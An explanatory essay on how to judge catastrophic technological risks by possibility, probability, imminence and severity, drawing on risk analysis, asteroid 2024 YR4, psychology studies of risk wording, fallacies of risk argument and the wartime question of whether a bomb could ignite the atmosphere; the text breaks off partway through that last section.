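# Possibility, Probability, Imminence and Severity in Judging Catastrophic Risks from Technology

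## The four questions and how they fit together

A catastrophic risk from technology is a chance that something people build or do will cause enormous harm, from many thousands of deaths to human extinction. Since the 1940s, scientists and governments have had to judge such fears about nuclear weapons, particle colliders, laboratory work on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The same four questions apply to each: whether the harm can happen, how likely it is, how soon it could come, and how bad it would be.

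Each question is about a scenario, meaning a specific chain of events. For a dam above a town, one scenario is that a flood overtops the dam, the wall gives way, and the water reaches the town before anyone can leave. "The dam is dangerous" is too vague to judge. Possibility is whether the harm can happen at all, which an engineer might settle by working out whether the valley could ever produce a large enough flood. Probability is how likely the harm is over a stated period and under stated conditions, such as over fifty years with the spillway in working order. Imminence is how soon the harm could occur, expressed as a date or as a spread of probability over time. Severity is how bad the harm would be, including whether the town could recover.

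The evidence differs for each question. Flood records help estimate the probability of a flood and a census of the town helps estimate its severity, but a census provides no information about the strength of the wall.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Three of the four questions appear in a standard definition from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each line of the answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole list:

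R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

With invented figures, the list for the dam over fifty years might have three outcomes: a slow leak (10%, no deaths), a flood with warning (2%, five deaths), and a collapse at night (0.1%, two thousand deaths). Multiplying each probability by its severity and adding the results gives the expected loss, which here is 0 + 0.1 + 2, or 2.1 deaths. Nearly all of that comes from the collapse, the least likely outcome, and none of the three outcomes would kill about two people.

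Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common saying that risk is probability times consequence, because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and to draw it as a curve showing the chance of at least each level of damage. The expected loss is the mean of the curve, and an analyst who reports only the mean leaves out a good deal of information. People also dispute how far expected loss should guide decisions about catastrophes.

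Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of accidents at nuclear power plants. The critics pointed out that any list of scenarios is finite, and they worried about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a line to the list for all "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the evidence, as with any other line. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet.

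The triplet has no separate term for time. In Kaplan and Garrick's examples, the likelihood of a turbine shutting down is given in occurrences per year, while the likelihood of a radiation leak from a train carrying spent nuclear fuel is given per shipment. The analyst picks the unit beforehand, and p covers the whole unit. An analyst who picks a century gets a probability that doesn't show whether the danger lies in the first decade or the last, so imminence has to be assessed separately. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later noted that the damage x can vary with time, but he kept the same three questions.

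### Three senses of "possible"

In the same talk, Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk", and that the committee gave up after four years. He also suggested, partly as a joke, that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings. "Possible", for example, has at least three meanings in arguments about technology.

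In one sense, something is possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A machine that puts out more energy than it takes in is impossible in this sense, and no progress in engineering will change that. In a stricter sense, something is possible if people could build it with foreseeable technology. A crewed ship that reaches another star within one lifetime breaks no known law of nature, but nobody has a workable design for one. Judgments about what is possible in the stricter sense go out of date, because what engineers can foresee changes.

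In the loosest sense, something is possible if nobody has ruled it out. This sense depends on what people know, so it can apply to things that are impossible in every other sense. Someone who has never looked up the thousandth decimal digit of pi cannot rule out that it is a 7, but if it is not a 7, it could never have been one. People can also rule out something that is in fact possible. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not, but the people who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

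Showing that a harm is feasible takes positive evidence, such as a calculation, an experiment or a working prototype, while showing that nobody has ruled it out takes only a gap in what is known. For a new technology there will be many such gaps. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion about what to do from the possibility of an event alone.

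### Probability spread over time

Most of the catastrophes that worry people have no record of past cases to count. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separated frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they treated as a measure of a state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale with a lottery in which a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence that person has, before the draw, of getting 632 or lower. The same number can then express confidence about an event that could happen only once.

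A probability also needs a period, and the link between the two is the hazard rate: the chance that the harm occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. To get through a hundred years without the harm, the world has to get through each year in turn, so the chances of escaping multiply. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the harm occurs at some point within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

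A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a hundred and 63% over a thousand. Adding up the yearly risks gives nearly the right answer for ten years, but for a thousand it gives 100%, which is far too high.

Two risks can have the same probability over a century and call for quite different plans. Suppose each has a 10% probability. The first has a constant hazard rate of about 0.105% a year. The second has a hazard rate of zero for the first thirty years, perhaps because the technology behind it does not exist yet, and a constant rate of about 0.150% a year after that.

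| Years from now | Chance so far, spread evenly | Chance so far, zero for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a preventive measure takes twenty years to put in place (its lead time). For the evenly spread risk, about 2.1 of the 10 percentage points fall before the measure is ready, even if work starts today, and each year of delay adds roughly another tenth of a point. For the delayed risk, work can start at any time in the next ten years and the measure will still be ready before the danger begins. A government could reasonably spend some of those years on research first, but it has good reason to keep checking the thirty-year estimate, because waiting is safe only if that estimate is right.

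A past without a catastrophe is weak evidence about small hazard rates. If the true rate is 0.1% a year, the probability of fifty years without the harm is 95%. If the rate is 0.01%, the probability is 99.5%, so fifty years without the harm barely help to distinguish the two rates. The same applies to Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios, where the absence of any occurrence so far is some evidence, but only weak evidence if the catastrophe is rare.

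### Severity as a spread of outcomes

One accident can end in many ways, so describing its severity usually takes a table of outcomes and their probabilities rather than a single number. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce such a table for the spent-fuel train. On one thousand-mile shipment, the chance of an accident exposing at least one person to a millirem or more of radiation, a very small dose, was about 12 in a million. The chance of an accident exposing at least a thousand people to a thousand millirem or more was about 2.6 in a million, and the chance of exposing that many to a million millirem or more was about 4 in a billion.

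The most severe outcomes differ in kind as well as in the number of deaths. A disaster that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about eighty million people but leave governments, farms and hospitals largely able to function. In a collapse those systems fail, so people keep dying after the original event, and it is uncertain whether the survivors could rebuild. Extinction rules out recovery. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would cause almost as many deaths as extinction, but it would leave about eighty million people who might rebuild. How much weight that difference deserves depends partly on whether one counts the people who would otherwise have lived later, which no measurement can settle.

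The worst outcomes also need their own probability, usually a conditional one, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. If a certain war has a 5% chance of happening this century, and extinction has a 2% chance given that war, then the chance of extinction by this route is 0.1%. The 2% needs its own supporting argument, separate from any argument for the 5%.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

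The asteroid 2024 YR4, though not a technology, is an unusually clear example because astronomers published separate answers to all four questions and publicly revised them within two months. A survey telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024. The scenario was that it would hit Earth at about 17 kilometres per second.

The date was the most certain part of the forecast, because the orbits fix the day on which the asteroid and Earth could meet. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the agency's earlier posts all gave it as 22 December 2032. Gizmodo's *NASA Flags Newly Discovered Asteroid as Top Earth Impact Threat* counted six possible dates between 2032 and 2074, of which the 2032 date was by far the most important. NASA estimated that the asteroid was 130 to 300 feet (40 to 90 metres) across, which it judged large enough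 to cause localized damage. The trade magazine R&D World reported an impact energy of roughly eight megatons of TNT, enough to devastate an area about the size of Washington, D.C.

The probability changed the most. The figures below come from NASA and from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review of the episode by an Air Force colonel then on assignment at NASA.

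| Date | Probability of impact on 22 December 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The asteroid did not change course during those weeks. Astronomers could say only that on the day in question it would be somewhere within a region that included Earth. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), the estimated chance of impact rose at first because Earth filled more of that region as observations shrank it. In a simplified version, if the possible positions stretch along a line a hundred Earths long, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to thirty-three Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If they shorten it again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

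These estimates were good by the standards of the field, but still imprecise. Borzych records that on the day NASA's centre calculated 3.1%, ESA's calculated 2.8% and an Italian group 2.3%. Gizmodo quoted NASA's centre as warning that such probabilities can easily be wrong "by a factor of a few" and occasionally by a factor of ten or more.

NASA called 2024 YR4's 3.1% the highest impact probability it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, but that record concerns only probability, one of the four questions. In 2004 the asteroid Apophis, which is about 335 metres across and has some 170 times the volume of 2024 YR4, briefly reached 2.7%. Few people who considered both probability and size would call 2024 YR4 the worse threat.

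Lead time mattered as well. According to Borzych, the asteroid would fade from view in April or May 2025 and stay out of sight until 2028. If the probability had still been a few percent when it faded, space agencies would have had to either plan a mission without knowing whether they needed one or wait three years, leaving only about four to build and fly a spacecraft. As a guideline, the group of space agencies that plans such missions begins work when a threat passes separate thresholds for imminence (an impact less than fifty years away), probability (above 1%) and severity (an object larger than fifty metres). The asteroid met all three by late January, but on 5 February the group chose to wait for the spring observations because it would lose little time by waiting.

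Astronomers also have two scales that combine the answers. Specialists use the Palermo scale, whose value PS is

PS = log₁₀ [ PI / (fB × DT) ], with fB = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

Here PI is the probability of impact, DT is the time to the possible impact in years, and E is the energy in megatons. fB is the background rate, the yearly chance that some object strikes Earth with at least that much energy. For eight megatons, it is about 0.0057, or one impact in roughly 176 years. On 18 February 2025 the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background chance over that period was about 4.5%, compared with 3.1% for 2024 YR4. The ratio is 0.70 and its logarithm is about −0.16. Even at its highest estimated probability, the asteroid was a little less likely to hit Earth by 2032 than some other object of equal or greater energy. The same calculation gives about −1.96 for the first estimate of 0.05%,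 consistent with the value just above −2 that Borzych reports.

In this formula, time is the wait until the possible impact. If that impact is ten times further off and everything else is unchanged, the score falls by exactly 1. It falls because the background has had ten times as long to produce an impact of its own, not because there is more lead time.

The Torino scale is for the public, and Chesley, one of the astronomers behind the Palermo scale, described it as clear and very simple. It gives a whole number from 0 to 10 based on probability and size. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, level 10 means that a collision is certain, could cause a global climatic catastrophe and may threaten civilization. 2024 YR4 went from level 1 to level 3 when its probability passed 1%, and stayed at level 3 when the probability rose to 3.1%. The date of the encounter doesn't affect the level, so an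 identical object due in 2062 would also be at level 3. The date matters only in the accompanying text, according to which a level 3 object deserves the attention of public officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

### What one answer implies about the others

If a harm cannot happen, that settles the other three questions, because its probability is zero over any period, it has no date, and its severity does not matter in practice. These answers are permanent if a law of nature rules the harm out, provided the reasoning is sound. Flawed reasoning here would be a case of argument failure. If the harm is impossible only because nobody can build the technology yet, its probability is zero only while that remains true, as in the thirty empty years in the example above.

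Knowing that a harm is possible does not settle its probability, imminence or severity. Objects with the energy of 2024 YR4 certainly can hit Earth, and by the Palermo formula they do so every couple of centuries, but nothing follows from that about whether this asteroid would hit on 22 December 2032. Even less follows when "possible" means only that nobody has ruled the harm out. A collision with the Moon on the same day was possible only in this sense. After an Earth impact had been ruled out, the probability of a lunar impact rose from 1.7% to 4.3%. The James Webb Space Telescope then observed the asteroid twice in February 2026, and NASA (2026) excluded a lunar impact too, with an expected miss of 21,200 kilometres. The agency attributed the change to better knowledge of the asteroid's position, not to a shift in its orbit.

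Probability and imminence are more closely tied. A full curve of probability over time, like either column of the table of years above, shows both. But a single probability for a whole century doesn't show when the event is likely to happen, and knowing the date isn't enough to work out the probability. For example, the possible impact date for the asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed the same while the estimated probability of impact rose about sixtyfold and then fell by a factor of nearly eight hundred.

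Severity is the most independent of the four because it describes what would follow *if* the harm occurred, and people can know that precisely even if the event will never happen. For example, the size of the asteroid 2024 YR4 is now known to within a few metres. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, put its diameter at 60.8 metres and noted that it cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

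## How speakers and listeners mix the questions up

The word "risk" mixes up some of the four questions. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical meanings, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of that event, its probability, and its expected loss. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) notes that in everyday speech, "high risk" can mean that bad consequences are very likely, that they are very severe, or some of both. Even when the phrase refers only to probability, people attach very different numbers to it. One official scale for medical risks put anything above 1% in the "high" band, while students and doctors took "high risk" to mean around 40% to 50%.

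Psychologists have run many experiments on how people choose and understand such words. Most of these experiments concern batteries, weather and sea levels, so applying the results to arguments about catastrophes requires some caution.

### "Can" and "possible"

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, ran four experiments in which participants saw how much a product varied and then wrote natural sentences about it using "can" or "will". In one example, laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, and they did the same when the outcome was bad. In a fifth experiment, people interpreting such sentences took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable. So listeners come to expect an outcome that the speaker chose because it was the most that could happen.

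"Possible" works in much the same way. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, review studies in which people called an outcome "possible" when its chance was only 5% to 10%, although listeners usually take the word to mean about 50%. They also describe a study of sea-level forecasts in which the same participants chose a rise that occurred in 10% of the projections, called it possible, and then put its chance at 50%.

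The data in Juanchich and Sirota's *How much will the sea level rise?* are less stark. Americans recruited online saw a chart of projections for 2100, ranging from 10 to 18 inches, and about thirty of them completed the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches." Of these, 37% chose the top of the range or beyond, 10% chose the bottom or below, and 53% chose a value in between. The outcomes they chose had an average frequency of 25%, but they judged them 58% likely. On average, they overestimated the chance by a factor of slightly more than two, which is a large error but less than a fivefold one.

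Even if participants meant "at least" the figure they gave, that cannot explain why they chose the maximum. A rise of 12 inches or more is far more common in the projections than a rise of exactly 12, but no projection lies above 18 inches, so "18 inches or more" is no more frequent than 18 inches. When Juanchich and her co-authors tested the idea directly in 2023, only a minority of their participants read predictions as upper or lower bounds, and those who did gave no higher probabilities.

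The same 2023 paper adds an important qualification. In most of the earlier studies the experimenters supplied the word "possible" and participants supplied only the outcome. When 114 British participants could choose both, only 4% of their usable sentences contained "possible", and only about 15% of their predictions were of extreme outcomes. Most people predicted the middle outcome, which was also the most frequent, and called it "likely" or "expected". So the taste for extremes belongs to certain words and isn't a general habit of speech. The overestimation remained, however. Participants put the chance of their chosen outcome at 64% on average, when its frequency in the chart was about 30%. (Between a quarter and a third of the sentences made no sense and had to be thrown out, so the exact figures are shaky.)

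In a later experiment in the series, 225 participants answered questions about a chart of battery lifetimes. They were quite accurate when asked how many batteries had lasted for a certain range of times, and their answers correlated strongly with the true counts (0.85). They did much worse when asked for the probability that a battery would last that long (0.44). They could evidently read the chart, so the error seems to arise when people turn a count into a probability.

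What people call possible also depends on whom they are talking to. In another study that the 2023 paper reviews, participants advising a landlord named the highest rent a flat could fetch, while those advising a prospective tenant named the lowest. Both statements can be true of the same flat. Similarly, in a public dispute, a campaigner who says an accident "could" kill a million people and an industry spokesman who says it "could" kill nobody may be referring to the same range of possible outcomes.

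Saying that a harm "can" happen does not always alarm people more, though. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen (2012) found that people thought the side effects a product "can" have were more frequent than the benefits it "can" have. Yet these warnings discouraged people less than the corresponding statistics did.

### Does a severe harm sound more likely?

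Severe events are usually rare, which makes it hard to test whether severity itself changes the probability people infer from a phrase. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) reports an experiment with 152 science students at Boston University. Half played a television forecaster and had to describe a 10% chance in words. The other half played viewers who heard that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities for it. The event was a devastating hurricane near Boston for some students and a few early snow flurries for others.

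The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane. The viewers all interpreted the same phrase, but most often put the hurricane at 1–10% and the flurries at 10–33%. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of disasters, and that listeners expect this and discount what they hear. If so, listeners take the same phrase to mean a lower probability when the harm is severe than when it is mild.

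Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, objected that the comparison mixed severity with base rate, meaning how common an event is. People use base rates when they interpret vague words. In research that Patt and Schrag cite, people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher number in London than in Madrid. A Bostonian who gives the hurricane a lower number than the snow may do so only because hurricanes are rarer.

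Harris and Corner ran three studies, with 101, 83 and 191 participants, in which they varied how bad an event would be but kept its base rate the same. The earlier result reversed, and participants read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were worse.

One proposed explanation for this is politeness. People soften bad news, and listeners know it. Teigen describes doctors who tell patients that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they believe it probably is, and patients often see through the understatement. A listener who adjusts upwards for this reason is trying to work out what the speaker really thinks, and may well be right. The other explanation is that underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Failing to prepare for a flood can be fatal, while preparing for one that doesn't come only wastes some sandbags, so it feels safer to err on the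 high side. A listener who does this is letting the flood's severity raise their estimate of its probability. Multiplying that inflated probability by the severity to get an expected loss then counts the severity twice.

Harris and Corner's result may not extend to harms as severe as extinction. Patt and Schrag describe an older experiment by Weber and Hilton in which people judged what probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" for conditions from warts to skin cancer. After learning that the conditions were equally common, people gave higher probabilities as severity rose, but lower ones again once the condition became life-threatening.

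### "Unlikely" and disagreement among experts

Scientific bodies often try to prevent misunderstanding by giving words fixed numerical meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, which suggest that people take the word to mean more than a low probability.

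Participants in the second experiment, 481 UK residents, read climate forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%. But the phrases had very different effects:

| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability understood | 24% | 19% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
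| Thought the scientist agreed with colleagues | 22% | 47% |
| Chose an outcome outside all the projections | 60% | 11% |

The last row comes from a task in which participants used a chart to complete a forecast of sea-level rise. Most participants given the word "unlikely" picked a value that no climate model in the chart had produced. A scientist who calls a large rise "unlikely", meaning a one-in-five chance, may therefore seem to be saying that it is outside the range of the models' results, or to be disagreeing with other scientists who predict it. This impression may come from everyday conversation, where people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure.

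Similar effects appeared in another experiment, in which 414 people read the forecasts as newspaper headlines rather than as part of an imagined discussion between scientists. Those who read "unlikely" thought that fewer scientists would agree. They also thought that the evidence for a rise in temperature was weaker, but the difference for a fall in rainfall was not statistically significant. The effects on concern were mixed. An experiment with 802 participants found no difference between wordings, while a later one with 873 found more concern about warming after the positive wording.

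Wording can also change what people advise or do even when the probability is the same. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, participants read about a woman considering a new migraine treatment. When the treatment had "some possibility" of helping, nearly everyone advised her to try it. When it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did, although people took both phrases to mean a chance of 30–35%. Juanchich and her colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

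Adding a number to the word "possible" helps somewhat. In the sea-level study by Juanchich and Sirota, 47% of participants who saw only "possible" chose an extreme outcome, compared with 3% of those who saw "possible (probability between 33% and 66%)". The second group still overestimated the chance of their chosen outcome, putting it at 55% when its frequency was 37%.

### Per trip, per day and per year

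The period over which a speaker states a probability affects how large the risk seems. In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), some participants read that a fatal accident occurs about once in every 3.5 million car trips, while others read that the chance of dying in an accident is about 1% over fifty years of driving, or some 40,000 trips. These are nearly the same claim, because 40,000 divided by 3.5 million is 1.1%. Of those who read the lifetime figure, 39% said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of those who read the single-trip figure.

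One likely reason is that people treat very small probabilities as all or nothing. Patt and Schrag write that people treat an event as impossible below some threshold and take precautions above it, sometimes more than the probability justifies. A danger of one in 3.5 million per trip falls below most people's threshold, but over 40,000 trips it adds up to about one in a hundred, which does not. People who consider each trip separately can therefore dismiss the danger every time.

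A shorter period can also make a risk seem larger. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, found that people felt more at risk from an illness when they read how many people it strikes "every day" rather than "every year". They attributed this to a day feeling closer and more concrete, whereas the longer period in the seat-belt study had its effect by taking the number across a threshold. Because the choice of period can change how dangerous something seems, risks need to be stated over the same period before they are compared.

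### Probability neglect

Sometimes people hardly respond to probability at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect" and argues that it happens when the outcome arouses strong emotions, so that people attend to how bad the worst case would be and ignore how likely it is. Harris and Corner studied a different effect, in which severity raised the probability that people had in mind. In probability neglect, people may know the probability, but it makes little difference to what they do.

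Sunstein drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical (median) answers were:

| Chance of the outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

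People would pay eighteen times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of the money as to avoid a remote chance of losing it. They would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid a remote chance of one, and the shock provokes more dread. The choices were hypothetical, and a small shock is much less serious than a catastrophe, but the pattern fits the all-or-nothing response to small risks.

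People can reasonably care a great deal about a severe outcome. Someone who hates electric shocks, for example, has good reason to pay more to avoid one than someone who doesn't mind them. But if the amount barely changes when the probability of a shock rises ninety-nine-fold, that is a sign of neglecting probability. A strong reaction to a frightening scenario is therefore poor evidence that the scenario is likely, and equally poor evidence that the worry is exaggerated, since people can also dread harms that are quite probable.

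### Errors of argument

The confusions so far concern how people hear a word or a number. People also mix the questions up when they argue, by answering one and drawing a conclusion about another. The philosopher Hansson (2004) named ten common errors of this sort in the essay *Fallacies of Risk*, which the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013) excerpted at length on her blog. Several bear directly on the four questions.

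The proof-seeking fallacy is the argument that no one should take action against X because there is no scientific proof that X is dangerous. Hansson grants that science needs strict standards of proof, because researchers build on one another's results and a false discovery does damage. But in decisions about risk, missing a real danger is often worse than guarding against one that turns out not to exist. In an invented example, the evidence gives a 40% chance that a factory solvent damages the liver. A journal would be right to reject a paper claiming that the solvent is toxic, but a manager who kept workers breathing it because its toxicity was unproven would be treating "not proven" as if it meant "improbable".

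The delay fallacy is the argument that because we will know more about X if we wait, we should make no decision about X now. Hansson considered it one of the most dangerous fallacies because its premise is true at every stage, so it can be used to postpone a decision forever. Meanwhile, the problem may get worse. Research may also fail to settle the matter, or may create new uncertainty by revealing mechanisms that nobody had thought of.

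Waiting for more information is sometimes reasonable, however. The space agencies that waited for more observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 in February 2025 had considered the drawbacks and found that they would lose very little by the delay. The fallacy is to mention the benefits of waiting and leave out the drawbacks. Weighing them requires knowing how soon the harm could come, how long prevention takes, and how likely new information is to arrive in time to change the decision.

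The sheer size fallacy is the argument that because people accept one risk, they should accept any smaller one. A company might say, for example, that its chemical is less dangerous than lightning. Hansson replies that nobody is choosing between the chemical and lightning. The useful comparison is with other chemicals that could do the same job, taking into account the benefits of each. Even a correct answer about probability doesn't settle whether a risk is worth taking. People also overlook this when they commit what he calls the technocratic fallacy, which is the belief that because scientists can best judge how dangerous something is, they should also decide whether it is acceptable.

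The consensus fallacy is to assume that, because one should ask experts, one should ask them for a single agreed opinion. Committees tend to reach unanimity by weakening their conclusions and leaving out scenarios that only a minority takes seriously. This matters more for catastrophes because experts often disagree about improbable, severe outcomes. Patt and Schrag cite earlier work by Patt that compared how different reports treated a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which scientists considered very unlikely and very harmful. Large, consensus-seeking assessments were less likely than smaller ones to provide information about it. A reader who inferred from its absence that a collapse could not happen would have misunderstood why it was left out.

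Spotting a fallacy does not show which side of a dispute is right, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Curry observed that in the climate debate, opponents of urgent action could accuse its supporters of the sheer size, technocratic, consensus and infallibility fallacies. (The infallibility fallacy is concluding that the public must be wrong whenever it disagrees with experts.) Supporters could accuse opponents of proof-seeking and delay in return, and each side would still have to produce its evidence.

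Another error, not among Hansson's ten, is to conclude that X is unlikely because it will not happen soon. This inference is sound only if the conclusion is limited to the same few years as the premise. A healthy thirty-year-old, for example, is very unlikely to die this year but certain to die eventually.

People make a similar mistake when they infer "nothing to do yet" from "not soon", which follows only if the harm is further off than the time needed to prevent it. Someone with good evidence that a harm is likely this century may also present it as if it were about to happen. When several years pass without it, listeners may mistakenly conclude that the original estimate was wrong.

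### Public scales with a single setting

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known public measure of catastrophic risk. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, first printed it in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. Midnight stands for catastrophe. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

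The Bulletin calls the Clock a metaphor and a warning, and says it does not use the Clock to forecast the future. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's first editor, explained that the Clock should reflect basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age rather than the ups and downs of international politics. That helps explain why it stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war may have been closer than at any other time.

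A level of continuous danger is something like a hazard rate, but a clock face shows time remaining. If the hazard rate is a steady 1% a year, the average wait for the catastrophe is about a hundred years, and it is still about a hundred after fifty years without one. On a real clock, fifty years would have brought midnight closer. No formula converts the seconds into a date or a probability, so the move from 89 to 85 seconds doesn't mean that catastrophe is 4% nearer or 4% more likely.

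The Clock also uses a single setting for several threats, which now include climate change, biological threats and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could be over within a day, while the worst effects of warming would build up over decades. A reader who sees the hands move cannot tell from the Clock alone whether the Bulletin thinks a harm has become more likely, nearer or worse. The Bulletin explains its reasons in a statement with each setting, but far fewer people see the statement than the number.

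The British government's terrorism threat levels are much more precise, because each level has a definition:

| Level | Official meaning |
|---|---|
| Low | An attack is highly unlikely |
| Moderate | An attack is possible, but not likely |
| Substantial | An attack is likely |
| Severe | An attack is highly likely |
| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future |

"Possible" causes less confusion here than in the experiments, because it has a fixed place between "highly unlikely" and "likely". Teigen makes the same point about ordered lists of probability words in general. The names of the levels are more misleading than the definitions. "Severe" refers only to the probability of an attack, though it suggests a terrible one. A knife attack by one person would count towards it just as a large bombing would. Moving from "severe" to "critical" means that an attack is expected sooner,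 regardless of how many people it might kill.

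## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere? The calculation of 1942 to 1946

During the Second World War, a few physicists working on the first atomic bomb had to judge whether the heat of the explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the world. The severity and date of this harm were never in doubt. It would kill everyone, and it would happen on the day of the first bomb test, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Its probability depended on whether such a reaction could sustain itself. If it could not, the probability was zero, however many bombs anyone exploded.

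### Teller's fear and Bethe's answer

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei release energy by fusing. All nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed. In a gas, that requires a higher temperature than anything on Earth had reached before the bomb.

In July 1942 a group of theorists met at Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller hoped to make a far more powerful weapon by using a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He also raised the danger that a bomb able to ignite deuterium might ignite nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

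Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun a few years earlier, checked Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview, quoted in Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023). *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Bethe's estimates indicated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the first bomb would be high enough. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his answer rested on theory alone.

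J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, a leading expert on how light scatters off electrons. (Wiescher and Langanke date the visit to summer 1942, which fits better with the meeting at Berkeley than Ball's date of July 1943.) Compton recalled in his memoirs that they agreed more experiments were needed.

A similar question came up in Germany in 1942, when Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction in uranium might continue without end. By Speer's account, Heisenberg did not give him a clear answer. For Speer, then, the disaster was possible only in the loose sense that nobody had ruled it out for him.

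### Energy produced and energy lost

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the American argument in August 1946 in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). It came a year after Trinity and may differ in detail from the wartime reasoning. But David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the project's calculations had given the same result.

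The argument compares two rates. A log keeps burning only if the flames produce heat faster than the log loses it, and the same is true of a nuclear fire in air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy produced per second

If the factor is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out. The reaction can spread only if the factor falls below 1 in each new region it enters. The three physicists were unsure of several quantities, so they chose the most dangerous plausible value for each.

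They began with the energy produced. The reaction they feared most was between two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the common form of nitrogen, which can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Two nitrogen nuclei can also react in ways that release less usable energy, but the calculation treated every reaction as releasing the full 17.7 MeV.

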